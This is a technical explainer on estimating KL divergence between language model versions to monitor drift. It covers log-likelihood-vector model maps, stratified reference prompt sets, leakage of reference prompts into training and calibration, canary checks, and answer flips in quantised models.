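A KL measurement applies only to the texts used to compute it, so a developer needs to know how many texts are enough and which kinds to include. The largest comparison on one fixed set of texts is the "model map" in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025). Momose Oyama and colleagues ran 1,018 language models on the same 10,000 texts and estimated the KL divergence between any two models using only the log-probabilities the models assigned to those texts.

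The texts come from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, scientific papers, program code and other material. The researchers left out five copyrighted categories, cut a million documents into pieces of at most 1,024 bytes, and drew 10,000 pieces at random. The average piece has 972 bytes, or about 240 tokens at four bytes per token. Each model processes every text once to compute the text's total log-probability. These 10,000 numbers form the model's log-likelihood vector.

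Computing a vector for a model with 7 billion parameters takes about ten minutes on one graphics processor. Comparing 1,018 models directly would involve more than 500,000 pairs, with each model scoring the others' responses. With vectors, each model runs once, and a developer who stores one number per text for each checkpoint can compare a new checkpoint with every earlier one.

### Why the variance of the log-ratio approximates KL

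For two models A and B, let d(x) = log(A(x)/B(x)) be the log-ratio for a text x. The average of d over texts sampled from A is KL(A‖B). Over texts from the Pile, which were sampled from neither model, the average only measures which model predicts the collection better. If A predicts code better and B predicts legal documents better by the same margin, the average can be zero even though the models differ a great deal.

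The model map uses the variance of d instead. The derivation is simplest for texts sampled from B. A's probabilities add up to one, so the average of A(x)/B(x), which equals e^d, is exactly 1:

$$1=\mathbb{E}_B\big[e^{d}\big]=1+\mathbb{E}_B[d]+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{E}_B[d^2]+\dots$$

If d is small, the later terms are negligible, and the average of d is about −½E[d²]. But the average of d under B is also −KL(B‖A), so KL(B‖A) is about ½E[d²]. The average of d is itself as small as d², which makes its square negligible, so E[d²] is nearly the same as the variance:

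$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(B\,\|\,A)\approx\mathrm{Var}(d)$$

Reversing the direction, or taking texts from a third distribution close to both models, changes the result only by terms of order d³. To estimate the variance from N texts, subtract each vector's own mean from its entries and call the results ξ_A and ξ_B. Then

$$2\,\mathrm{KL}\approx\frac{1}{N}\,\|\xi_A-\xi_B\|^2$$

so the squared distance between two vectors, divided by the number of texts, approximates twice the KL.

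In the "Sorry" and "Sure" example, the true KL is 0.037 nats in one direction and 0.044 in the other. The estimate, half the variance, is 0.030 on responses from the vetted checkpoint and 0.053 on responses from the updated model, which is a tolerable error for a modest change.

### When the approximation fails

Rare outputs cause much larger errors. In the earlier example, an output's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.1, and the true KL is 0.10 or 0.60 nats, depending on direction. Half the variance is only 0.0025 on the vetted checkpoint's responses, because the output hardly ever appears there, and 2.2 on the updated model's responses.

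The variance can even be zero after a serious change. Suppose the updated model gives a new kind of answer 20% of the time and otherwise keeps its old answers in their old proportions. Every stored response from the vetted checkpoint is then 0.8 times as likely as before, so log(vetted/updated) is 0.22 nats for each one. The variance of this log-ratio is zero, but its average is exactly KL(vetted‖updated). With stored responses from the vetted checkpoint, a developer should use that average or the exact token-level sum, and keep the variance method for texts that neither version wrote.

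Long texts can inflate the estimate. Suppose one model is better by 0.1 nats per token on half the texts and worse by 0.1 on the other half. Over 240 tokens, the log-ratio is 24 or −24, and half its variance is 288 nats. Over 24 tokens, half the variance is 2.88 nats. Texts ten times as long give an estimate a hundred times as large, although the true KL grows roughly in proportion to length.

The original study checked the approximation in two ways. For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, a token-level variant of the distance correlated at 0.893 with the exact sum of token-level KLs. For whole texts, the correlation across pairs of 287 models was 0.904, but the comparison value was also an approximation computed from the same log-probabilities. A correlation also stays the same if every estimate is too large by the same factor, so neither check confirms the size of the values.

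Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, extended the method to responses given a prompt. They compared its results with KL estimates from sampled responses and found a rank correlation of 0.94 for eight chat models and 0.83 for 24. In the eight-model test, the vectors used responses written by those same eight models, which favours the approximation. The method is good at ordering pairs of models from near to far, but less reliable for estimating the KL divergence between them in nats.

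### What counts as a large KL

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to many kinds of model pairs, using the same 10,000 texts. It reports bits per byte because models divide text into tokens differently. The last column gives the paper's medians in nats per token, again assuming four bytes per token.

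| Models compared | Median KL, bits per byte | Roughly, nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.011 | 0.03 |
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, early in training | 0.067 | 0.19 |
| Same design and data, different random seeds | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Base model and fine-tuned version | 0.40 | 1.1 |
| Original and 8-bit quantised copy | 0.44 | 1.2 |
| Original and 4-bit quantised copy | 0.49 | 1.4 |
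| Two models of the same family | 0.95 | 2.6 |
| Two models chosen at random | 2.2 | 6.1 |

The rows come from different sets of models. The checkpoints are from Pythia, a family of models released with snapshots from throughout their training, and the random seeds cover only its 410-million-parameter version. The quantised copies come from 50 popular models and the fine-tuned versions from 66 pairs. The effects of fine-tuning vary especially widely. Its mean KL is 1.5 bits per byte, almost four times the median, because a few versions moved very far from their base models.

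The figures for quantised copies are hard to believe. Kishino and colleagues estimate that the texts carry about 0.71 bits of information per byte. A KL of 0.44 would mean that encoding the original model's output with the 8-bit copy's probabilities takes 0.44 extra bits per byte, so the copy would be badly damaged. Yang and colleagues measured an 8-bit copy directly and found a KL of 0.00045 nats per token. The value here is about 2,700 times as large. Their 4-bit copy was at least 200 times as far from the original as their 8-bit copy, whereas the two medians in the table differ by only 11%.

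Differences in models and quantisation software may explain some of this gap. Random computing noise probably doesn't, because what appears to be a re-uploaded copy of Llama 3 8B is only 0.003 nats per text from the original on the model map. Text length is a more likely cause, because the variance method exaggerates consistent differences on long texts. Kishino and colleagues found differences of this kind across eight Llama 2 models, where 8-bit quantisation shifted the log-probabilities of the 10,000 texts in nearly the same pattern, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

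The table therefore gives a rough ordering but is a poor basis for setting alarm levels. A developer can build a more useful scale by running the reference set on past versions of its own model, including updates that passed full testing and, if possible, one it had to withdraw.

Between steps 120,000 and 130,000 of Pythia's training, comparing checkpoints ten times as far apart raised the KL by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.1, depending on model size, while the squared distance between the weights grew about tenfold. Much of the movement in the weights either hardly affected the output or cancelled out. But Pythia trained on the same mixture of data throughout. A deployed model that learns from new feedback may keep moving in one direction, and its KL from the vetted checkpoint would then grow much faster.

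### How much the result depends on the texts

With 10,000 texts, sampling error is small. The KL between steps 100,000 and 101,000 of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model is 0.023 bits per byte, with a standard error of 0.00042 (about 2%). The KL between that model and the 6.9-billion-parameter version is 1.7 bits per byte, with a standard error of 0.060 (about 4%). The error shrinks with the square root of the number of texts, so 1,000 texts would give errors of about 6% and 11%.

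Kishino and colleagues also drew a second set of 10,000 texts from the Pile and recomputed the KL between all the checkpoints of one model. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.99, which confirms that the sample was large enough to represent the Pile. The researchers did not test other kinds of text.

Other kinds of text can give very different results. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira include SmolTulu, a small model made by training SmolLM2 further on Tulu3, a public collection of instructions and answers. The average log-probability of a Tulu3 answer rose by 108 nats, but that of an answer in Infinity-Instruct, a similar collection, fell by 34.5 nats. Whether the update seems to have made the model better or worse at predicting good answers therefore depends on which collection is used to test it. The researchers leave open how the method performs on multilingual data, code and longer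 interactions.

Cleaning the data also affects the result. Both map studies raise the lowest 2% of log-probabilities to a fixed minimum so that a few extremely unlikely texts don't dominate. For the Pythia comparisons, Kishino and colleagues also removed the 300 texts whose log-probabilities jumped the most between checkpoints. The text with the largest jump was a meaningless string of repeated symbols. Removing these texts is reasonable for drawing a map, but a drift monitor with the same rule would discard the texts on which the model had changed most. It would be better to keep them, report them separately and have someone read them.

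In the model map, 82 dimensions account for 95% of the variation among the 1,018 models, so many of the ten thousand texts distinguish the models in the same way. A much smaller set could reproduce the map, but the texts it leaves out may be the ones that reveal a narrow change that none of those models exhibits.

### Sampling what users actually ask

A random sample of logged requests is a good basis for a reference set because the average KL over it estimates the drift users encounter. The sample should cover several weeks, since students' questions in exam season can differ a lot from those in the holidays. It should also limit how many requests come from the same user, because one company sorting a million invoices could otherwise fill the set with near-copies of a single prompt.

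Statisticians correct for such clusters by computing an effective sample size. For N prompts in groups of m, with a correlation of ρ between the KL values within a group, it is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If 1,000 prompts come from 100 users, ten from each, and the KL divergences for prompts from the same user have a correlation of 0.5, the average divergence is only as precise as one from about 180 independent prompts.

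Each entry in the prompt set needs to contain everything the model saw, including the developer's hidden instructions, the formatting and any earlier messages. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira found that adding "Let's think step by step" to every prompt, or repeating the prompt, shifted the log-probabilities systematically across hundreds of models. If the developer changes the formatting between two measurements, the KL divergence will include the effect of that change.

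Some behaviour appears only late in a conversation, so a set of opening messages will miss it. With a stored conversation, the developer can compute the KL at each of the model's turns, given everything before it. The developer can do the same with agent transcripts, in which a model edits files, runs commands and reads the results. The KL should include only the tokens that the model writes. The probability of a given command returning a given result is the same whichever version ran it, so the results cancel in the log-ratio.

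Transcripts written by the vetted checkpoint are enough to estimate KL(vetted‖updated). KL(updated‖vetted) is harder to estimate because the updated model may open a different file from the one in the transcript, and the stored results then no longer fit. The developer therefore has to let the updated model work in a copy of the original environment. It takes less work to stop each transcript at a random turn and have the updated model write only the next one. This measures how the versions differ at a single step but leaves out how early differences lead to different situations later. With either method, 50 turns from one transcript form a cluster and give far less information than 50 independent prompts.

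### Strata and weights

A purely random sample contains few examples of anything rare. If 0.1% of requests are for help with something dangerous, 1,000 random prompts will contain one on average. The usual solution is to divide the traffic into groups (strata), such as code, medical questions, each major language and dangerous requests, and sample a chosen number of prompts from each.

The plain average over such a set no longer describes ordinary use, because it gives rare groups too much influence. To correct this, weight each stratum by its share of real traffic:

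$$\bar K=\sum_h W_h\,\bar K_h$$

Here $W_h$ is stratum h's share of traffic and $\bar K_h$ is the average KL of its prompts. Suppose everyday English questions make up 70% of traffic, code 20%, other languages 9.9% and dangerous requests 0.1%, with 250 prompts in each stratum. After an update, the average KL is 2 nats for dangerous requests and 0.02 nats for each other stratum. The plain average over the 1,000 prompts is 0.515 nats, and the weighted average is 0.022 nats.

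The weighted average correctly implies that most users will notice little, but it doesn't show the hundredfold difference on the dangerous requests. If the developer counts each dangerous request as a hundred ordinary ones because mistakes there do more harm, the average becomes 0.20 nats. This may be sensible for deciding whether to release an update, but it depends on a judgement about harm and no longer estimates what a typical user experiences. Anyone who publishes it should also publish the weights.

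A single average can't replace the results for each stratum, so a useful report gives each stratum's average, standard error, number of prompts and largest individual values. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) provides a precedent, using the average log-probability in each domain to decide how much training data to take from that domain.

The weights should also stay fixed between readings. If KL is 0.05 nats on code and 0.01 elsewhere, the weighted average is 0.018 when code makes up 20% of traffic and 0.026 when it makes up 40%. A developer who updated the weights to match that shift would see measured drift rise by almost half, even if the model had not changed.

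The number of prompts each stratum needs depends on whether the goal is to estimate the overall average or to measure the stratum itself. The overall average is most precise when each stratum's share of the prompts is proportional to its share of traffic multiplied by the standard deviation of its KL values. A stratum with 0.1% of traffic and ten times the usual standard deviation would then get about 1% of the prompts, or ten in a set of 1,000. That is far too few to measure the stratum itself. If its KL values have a standard deviation of 2 nats, estimating their mean with a standard error of 0.2 nats takes 100 prompts.

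The same principle applies when each prompt has its own chance of selection. Suppose a developer draws n prompts, with replacement, from a pool of N, and prompt s has probability $\pi_s$ on each draw. The developer can divide each KL value by $N\pi_s$ and average the results. A prompt with five times the usual chance then counts one fifth as much each time it appears, so its expected contribution is the same as under equal chances. The average is an unbiased estimate of the pool's mean KL as long as no prompt's chance is zero.

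*Likelihood Variance as Text Importance for Resampling Texts to Map Language Models* (Oyama, Kishino and colleagues, 2025) used such weights to reduce the computation needed for the model map, favouring texts whose log-probabilities varied most between models. About 2,200 distinct texts selected this way gave distances as accurate as those from 5,000 random texts. But with about 1,000 texts, the method predicted benchmark scores no better than random selection did.

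This method has a serious weakness for drift monitoring. If every past version refused a dangerous request in almost the same words, the log-probabilities of the refusal hardly vary, so the prompt is unlikely to be selected. If the next update then weakens the refusal, the set will probably miss the change. If the prompt is selected, its large weight makes the average jump. Developers can avoid both problems by setting a minimum selection probability for every prompt and sampling high-stakes prompts as a separate stratum.

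Prompts chosen for sensitivity also need a separate stratum because they don't represent users' requests. Examples are the near-ties that Chauvin and colleagues use to detect any change in the weights. The developer has to keep the whole set out of the training data and renew it as usage changes.

### How many prompts are enough

Suppose an update changes the model's answers to a share q of all requests. The chance that N independent random prompts include none of the affected requests is

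$$(1-q)^N\approx e^{-qN}$$

If a change affects 0.1% of requests, a set of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of including no affected prompt. If it affects 0.3%, the chance is 5%. For a 95% chance of including at least one affected prompt, the set needs about 3/q prompts, where q is the fraction of requests affected. That is 3,000 prompts for a change that affects 0.1% of requests and 30,000 for one that affects 0.01%. In a service with ten million requests a day, even 0.01% is 1,000 requests.

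A single affected prompt may go unnoticed because it barely moves the average, and sampling noise can hide its individual value or produce similar values on unchanged prompts. Several affected prompts give stronger evidence. If the change affects 0.1% of requests, the developer needs about 9,200 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least five affected ones.

Strata reduce these numbers considerably if the developer guesses correctly where changes might occur. Suppose medical questions make up 1% of traffic and an update changes the answers to 1% of them, or 0.01% of all requests. A stratum of 300 medical prompts has a 95% chance of including at least one affected question, whereas a random sample would need about 30,000 prompts for the same chance. If the update changes answers to legal questions instead, the medical prompts don't help detect it.

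Adding prompts doesn't help if the change depends on a cue that none of them contains. An update might alter the model's behaviour only after a certain phrase, or only when a particular software tool is available. If the reference set doesn't include that phrase or tool, the measured KL divergence stays at the noise floor.

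## Compressed models scored on Wikipedia text: reference sets that leak or age

A reference set can stop being useful even if nobody edits it, because its texts may get into the training data or people may start using the model for things the set doesn't cover. Both problems have come up with the Wikipedia text that hobbyists and researchers use to score compressed models.

Many open models need more memory than a home computer has, so people shrink them by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary hardware, includes a tool that measures how much this changes a model's output. According to llama.cpp's *Perplexity*, the user first runs the full-precision model over the test part of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles released in 2016, and saves its output probabilities. For Llama 3 8B, the file is 37 GiB. The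 user then runs each quantised copy over the same text, and the tool averages KL(original‖copy) over the tokens. The original serves as the vetted checkpoint. Researchers also use this procedure. In *Shifter Quantization*, Huang (2026) scored 147,900 tokens from 580 passages. That is 255 per passage, because the tool skips the first half of each 512-token passage, where the model has little context.

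The tool rounds the saved probabilities to save space, so even an unchanged model has a small nonzero KL divergence. The original Llama 3 8B scores 0.00055 nats per token against its own saved file. The 8-bit copy scores 0.00136, so rounding could account for up to 40% of that figure.

### Calibration on the text used for scoring

Quantising every weight to the same low precision does more damage than necessary, because some weights affect the output much more than others. Calibration runs a sample text through the model to find which weights matter most on that text, and the quantiser then keeps those weights more precise. The instructions for llama.cpp's calibration tool give the training part of WikiText as an example of a suitable text. A user who follows the example calibrates on Wikipedia articles and then scores the result on other Wikipedia articles.

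The scores for Llama 3 8B include copies made with and without calibration on Wikipedia text. The KL values are in nats per token.

| Format | No calibration | Calibrated on Wikipedia | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit (q4_K_M) | 0.031 | 0.028 | 10% |
| 4-bit, smaller (q4_K_S) | 0.043 | 0.032 | 26% |
| 3-bit (q3_K_M) | 0.102 | 0.084 | 17% |
| 2-bit (q2_K) | 0.445 | 0.332 | 25% |

Calibrating the 2-bit copy on 1,000 tokens of Wikipedia text reduced KL by 24%, and using ten million tokens reduced it by 25%, so a small sample was enough for nearly all of the reduction. Part of that reduction may be a real improvement that would appear on any text, and part may be a better fit to Wikipedia. These scores cannot separate the two because the calibration text and the scoring text both come from Wikipedia.

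Studies that change only the calibration text can separate them. Three such studies are *LoopQuant* (2026), *WaterSIC* (2026) and *KurTail* (2025). They report perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The logarithm of the ratio of two perplexities is the difference in log-loss per token. C4 and RedPajama are large collections made up mostly of web pages.

| Study and model | Scored on | Calibrated on similar text | Calibrated on other text | Difference in nats per token |
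|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoopQuant, Ouro 1.4B | WikiText-2 | 9.86 | 10.57 (C4) | 0.07 |
| LoopQuant, Ouro 2.6B | WikiText-2 | 8.27 | 9.41 (C4) | 0.13 |
| WaterSIC, Llama 3.2 1B, 2-bit | C4 | 17.4 to 17.7 (RedPajama) | 23.5 to 23.8 (WikiText-2) | 0.3 |
| KurTail, Llama 3.2 3B | WikiText | 9.0 | 9.1 to 9.3 (three sets) | 0.01 to 0.03 |

Calibrating the Ouro models on WikiText-2 improved their WikiText-2 scores, but their accuracy on other tasks stayed about the same. *TWLA* (2026) found the same pattern with both WikiText-2 and C4. Calibrating on either dataset improved perplexity on that dataset, while average accuracy was comparable. The size of the effect depends heavily on the method. The choice of calibration text made little difference for KurTail, which uses the text only to learn how to rotate the weights before quantising them.

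The effect of calibration text also depends on how far the model is compressed. In *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization*, Jiang, Chen and Tian (2026) added training questions from several benchmarks to a general calibration text. At 4 bits, average accuracy barely changed. At 2 bits, with an iterative method called SignRound V2, accuracy rose by 3.86 percentage points on three benchmarks whose training questions were in the mixture and by 0.20 on five benchmarks that had none. Marking wrong answers as correct in the calibration text preserved about 90% of the average gain, so the gain came mostly from exposure to that kind of text rather than from the answers.

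Unsloth, a company that publishes its own quantised models, says that calibrating on Wikipedia makes its competitors' quantised models look better than they are on the usual KL test. Unsloth has a commercial interest in this claim, but the studies above make it plausible, especially at 2 or 3 bits. But calibrating on text similar to the test text doesn't always give the lowest KL. A user quoted on a Hugging Face page got lower KL from a varied calibration file that included code than from Wikipedia text of the same length.

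Keeping the scoring text separate from the calibration text solves only part of the problem. *REAL-Q* (2026) calibrates on WikiText-2, scores on its test split, and takes the lower KL as evidence of generalisation to unseen text. Using the test split rules out memorised passages, but the text still comes from Wikipedia. *REAL-Q* also describes its 2,048 calibration samples of 2,048 tokens each as a small fraction of the collection. However, *WaterSIC* counts only 1,189 sequences of that length in the whole training split, so the samples must cover much of it more than once.

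### Readings on longer and more varied inputs

The Wikipedia test set has not changed since 2016, but people now use models to write code, call software tools and read long documents. *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark*, by localbench, scores quantised models on about 250,000 tokens covering these uses as well as chat, science questions and non-Latin scripts, with inputs of up to about 30,000 tokens. It puts the usual KL for a common 4-bit format at 0.01 to 0.03 nats on short Wikipedia passages and reports higher values on its own texts. Those texts differ from the Wikipedia passages in length, subject and formatting, so the comparison doesn't show which difference raises KL. The benchmark also computes KL from each model's 40 most likely tokens instead of the full vocabulary.

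In a small test reported in *Spark X2.5 4B GGUF*, the hobbyist Mintche scored copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on passages of about 4,000 and 16,000 tokens from one collection of texts. None of the passages came from the calibration data.

| Copy | KL at 4,000 tokens | KL at 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.0014 | 0.0027 |
| 6-bit, no calibration | 0.0137 | 0.0219 |
| 6-bit, calibrated on short passages | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
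| 6-bit, calibrated on short and long passages | 0.0089 | 0.0099 |

The 8-bit copy's KL doubled. But each column is based on only two passages, and the original model's perplexity rose from 6.9 to 8.6, so the second pair included harder text as well as longer context. The uncalibrated 6-bit copy's KL from the original was 1.4 times the calibrated copy's at 4,000 tokens and 2.2 times at 16,000. A developer who tested only short passages would have underestimated how much calibration helped.

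Longer or more up-to-date texts don't necessarily rank compressed models better. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 quantised copies of a Qwen model. The rank correlation between KL and benchmark scores was −0.72 when KL was measured on Wikipedia passages of either 512 or 8,192 tokens, and −0.73 when it was measured on answers to a mixture of instructions. But these correlations came mostly from badly degraded copies. Among the 17 copies with the lowest KL, which are the ones people are most likely to choose from, the correlation was close to zero on all three texts. The choice of text matters more for a drift monitor, which usually compares the measured KL with a fixed tolerance in nats. If the measured KL is half its true value for current use, an update can pass when it should not.

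### How reference prompts get into training

Most calibration methods choose the low-precision weights so that the copy's internal outputs on the calibration text stay close to the original's. An anchor penalty has much the same effect during training, by penalizing KL from the vetted checkpoint on chosen prompts. A continually trained model can also be exposed to its reference prompts in other ways. Contamination nearly always raises the score on an ordinary benchmark, but with KL it can make drift look larger or smaller than it is on comparable prompts outside the set, depending on how the exposure happens.

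Prompts can leak into ordinary training data, for instance when a reference set borrows questions from a public benchmark that someone later adds to the training mixture. If the model trains on answers written by people or another model, KL on those prompts rises. Suppose the updated model learns to give one new answer half the time, and the vetted checkpoint gave that answer a probability of 10⁻²⁰, which is normal for any particular answer of 20 or more tokens. If the other answers keep their relative probabilities, KL(vetted‖updated) is 0.69 nats and KL(updated‖vetted) is 22.3. With ten such prompts in a set of 1,000, the averages rise by 0.007 and 0.22 nats, although users who ask other questions may see no change.

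Training on the vetted checkpoint's own stored answers has the opposite effect at first, because learning to imitate samples from that checkpoint minimises KL(vetted‖updated). But if the developer stored only one answer per prompt and training repeats it many times, the updated model memorises that answer, and the reading then depends on the estimator. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the vetted checkpoint gave the stored one a probability of 0.5 while the updated model gives it 0.99. The plain log-ratio for the stored token is −0.68 nats, while the exact sum over both tokens is 1.61 nats. True KL is never negative, so a clearly negative average from the plain estimator over a large stored set is good evidence of a leak.

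Leaks of reference prompts into training data through logged conversations are the hardest to prevent for a company that, like Cursor, trains on its users' interactions, because the best reference prompts come from the same logs. Reinforcement learning on a reference prompt will usually change the model's answers to that prompt more than its answers to similar prompts that weren't in training, so the measured KL divergence will be too high.

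Monitoring can add the reference prompts to the training logs. If the developer runs the reference set through the live service at every checkpoint, and there is a checkpoint every five hours, each prompt is logged about 1,750 times a year, along with the current version's answer. Training on these answers keeps the model from changing on the reference prompts while it continues to change elsewhere, so the measured KL divergence stops rising too early. The developer can avoid this by running the reference set on a separate machine that writes nothing to the training logs.

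### When the monitor becomes a training target

Using the reference prompts in an anchor penalty ruins their KL divergence as a measure of drift. Training favors weight changes that improve the new task at a low penalty, and changes that barely affect the reference prompts incur almost no penalty, whatever they do to other requests. Developers may still want to reuse these prompts because they are already available and the penalty lowers the KL divergence that developers watch.

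The approximation ½δᵀFδ from the forgetting experiments illustrates this. Suppose a model has two weights, and progress on the new task depends only on the sum of their movements, which has to reach 0.2. Users' requests are equally sensitive to both weights, with F equal to 100 for each. The reference prompts have a sensitivity of 100 to the first weight and none to the second, because the set lacks prompts that the second weight affects. Without a penalty, training moves each weight by 0.1, and KL is 0.5 nats on the reference set and 1 nat on users' requests. With a strong penalty, training moves only the second weight, by 0.2. KL then falls to zero on the reference set but doubles to 2 nats on users' requests.

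Real models have billions of weights, and penalizing drift on a varied set of anchor prompts may well reduce drift on other requests too. The experiments described below, on models trained with harmful medical advice, test how far that reduction extends. Measuring it requires prompts that the penalty did not use.

von Rad, Cao and Geiger, in *UNICOMP*, suspect that the same thing has happened to a whole research field. Compressed models keep nearly all their factual knowledge but lose more of their reasoning, and the researchers suggest that this is because developers of compression methods have long tested them on knowledge benchmarks. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. When they calibrated pruned models, which have some of their weights removed, on reasoning problems instead of web text, a Llama model's score on school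 mathematics rose from 36.9% to 55%. The same change brought no significant gain for quantised models, so neglect in calibration explains only some of the loss.

### A hidden twin of the reference set

The most direct check for leaks is to compare the monitoring prompts with a second set kept out of daily work. The developer collects twice as many prompts as needed, splits them at random, uses one half for routine monitoring and reserves the other for this check. Because the split is random, both halves have the same expected KL, so a gap larger than chance suggests that training affected the exposed half differently. A lower KL on the exposed half suggests an anchor penalty or imitation of stored answers, and a higher KL suggests training on new answers.

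The split has to keep related prompts together. If one customer's near-identical requests end up in both halves, leaking one half partly leaks the other, and the gap shrinks. *SHq* (2026) takes its calibration, validation and scoring texts from separate ranges of documents for this reason. The equivalent for logged requests is to assign each account or company entirely to one half.

Suppose the per-token KL varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.03 nats. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.003 nats at the 5% level, the developer needs about 1,570 prompts in each half. The developer can remove much of the variation between prompts by also measuring each prompt on an updated version that predates the suspected leak, then subtracting that reading. If the two versions' readings have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts, about 630 prompts per half are enough.

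A leak that affects only a few prompts barely moves the average. If 20 of 1,000 prompts leaked and their KL rose by 0.15 nats each, the average gap would again be 0.003, but the leaked prompts would stand out among the highest individual readings. Comparing the top 2% of the two halves would detect the leak more easily than comparing the means.

The hidden twin loses its value if developers use it for too many decisions. Suppose a developer trains ten candidate updates with the same true drift and releases the one with the lowest reading on the hidden set. If each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.001 nats, the released model's reading will be about 0.0015 nats too low on average. Repeating this for months selects for models that happen to do well on those prompts, even though no model was trained on them.

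A twin drawn from the same source also can't detect training that favours that whole kind of prompt. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, calibration on a benchmark's training questions raised scores on its separate test questions, and would have raised them on a hidden half of those test questions too. This does no harm if the reference set matches what users ask, because the model has stayed closer to the vetted checkpoint on their requests. If users ask for something else, the result may understate drift on their requests, and checking for this takes prompts from another source. Unsloth now tests its copies on 300 unseen prompts from coding, mathematics and other collections as well as on the usual texts.

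### Marker strings and duplicate searches

To help keep the reference set out of the training data, the developer can put a marker string, often called a canary, in every file containing reference prompts. The marker is a long random sequence of characters, and searching for it before each training run finds copied files. The developer can also use the marker to test the finished model. A model that has not seen a random string of 32 hexadecimal digits should assign it a log-probability of about −89 nats. If the updated model assigns the marker −20, it has almost certainly trained on it. Comparing the marker with 999 random strings that never appeared in any file gives a p-value without assumptions about the model. If the marker has the highest probability of all 1,000, the p-value is 0.001.

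A model's failure to reproduce the marker is weak evidence that the prompts did not leak. Someone may have copied the prompts without the file header that contains the marker, or the prompts may have reached training through conversation logs, which do not include it. A model may also fail to remember a string that it saw only once.

Duplicate searches check the training data for the prompts themselves, for example by flagging any document that shares a run of 13 words with one. They find exact copies with little computation but miss translations and rewordings. If every prompt includes the same hidden instructions, they also flag thousands of harmless documents, so the search should skip those instructions. Comparing numerical representations of meaning can find reworded copies, but it produces more false matches that someone has to read. Searching for the answers alone isn't enough, because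 Jiang and colleagues got most of their effect with wrong answers attached to the prompts.

Test text can also be filtered by date. *Task-Phase-Conditioned Expert Routing Is Not a Reliable Proxy for Quantization Sensitivity* (2026) replaced Wikipedia with about 331,000 tokens of program code and excluded repositories created before June 2024, to reduce the chance that the model had trained on them. This only helps if the cutoff is later than the model's training data. If a model is trained on new data every few hours, public text stops meeting that condition almost as soon as it appears.

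For logged conversations, it is more dependable to hold some back before training. The developer can use a fixed rule on account numbers to exclude, say, 1% of accounts from every update and draw all future reference prompts from those accounts. The developer still needs to search for duplicates, since an excluded user may send the same form letter as users who aren't excluded.

### Replacing prompts without losing the history

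Fresh requests from accounts held back from training also make it possible to tell leakage from ageing. Suppose the KL divergence is 0.004 nats per token on the exposed half of the reference set, 0.010 on the hidden half, and 0.018 on a new sample of this month's requests. The two halves differ only in exposure, so leakage has lowered the reading by about 0.006. The hidden half and the new sample are both unexposed but come from different periods, so changes in what people ask account for about 0.008.

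Replacing the whole set at once would make the monitor's reading jump from 0.004 to 0.018 even though the model hadn't changed. To avoid this, the developer might replace a quarter of the prompts every three months, so that each prompt is used for a year. The outgoing and incoming quarters would both be scored on the same checkpoints for a while. If the old quarter gives 0.010 and the new one 0.016 on the same checkpoint, the 0.006 difference comes from the prompts, not from an update. Retired prompts can then go into the anchor penalty, where exposure no longer matters.

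KL allows a better repair because new prompts need no answer key or grader. The developer can run them on the vetted checkpoint and every other saved version, which gives the same drift history as if the prompts had been in use from the start. If the developer adds tool-calling prompts in June, the rebuilt history may show that drift on them began with an update in February. Rebuilding the history takes longer for KL(updated‖vetted), because each saved version has to write its own responses to the new prompts.

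All this depends on keeping old checkpoints. A model with 100 billion weights takes 200 GB at 16 bits per weight, so saving one every five hours would fill 350 TB in a year. Saving one per week needs about 10 TB a year and keeps the history accurate to within a week. The developer should measure the noise floor of the current software, then use that software to run all versions.

Rebuilt histories can be misleading if later versions trained on logs that contained the new prompts. Suppose KL on prompts from May rises suddenly at the first update that used May's logs. If KL on prompts from the held-back accounts shows no such rise, the model has probably learned those particular May conversations, and the developer should leave them out of the set. A multi-turn conversation logged in May also contains answers from May's version, so scoring the vetted checkpoint on later turns compares the two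 versions in contexts that only May's version would have produced. Keeping only the user's first message avoids this problem but drops the rest of the conversation. To keep the later turns, the developer can have the vetted checkpoint write its own replies while a person or another model plays the user.

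## Compressed models that change their answers: the size and direction of a shift

Even on clean and representative prompts, KL divergence does not measure how many answers have changed or whether the new ones are better. Researchers have studied both questions mostly in compressed models, because it is easy to make dozens of quantised copies and compare each one with its original.

Researchers used to judge a compressed model mainly by its benchmark accuracy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) showed that many of a model's answers can change even when its accuracy doesn't. Dutta and colleagues counted flips, answers that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) had already used the term for upgrades of image classifiers. Dutta and colleagues compared five chat models of 6 to 70 billion parameters with copies made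 by six quantisation schemes. On seven benchmarks, the copies' accuracy mostly stayed within two percentage points of the original models' accuracy, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

These are the results for Llama 2 13B on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The original answered 53.5% correctly.

| Copy (quantisation method) | Change in accuracy, points | Flips |
|---|---|---|
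| 8-bit (GPTQ) | +0.07 | 0.4% |
| 8-bit (bitsandbytes) | −0.10 | 3.4% |
| 4-bit (GPTQ) | −0.14 | 6.5% |
| 4-bit (bitsandbytes) | −1.31 | 8.1% |
| 8-bit (SmoothQuant) | −1.34 | 8.7% |

In the 4-bit GPTQ copy, about 3.3% of answers went from right to wrong and 3.2% from wrong to right, so accuracy hardly moved.

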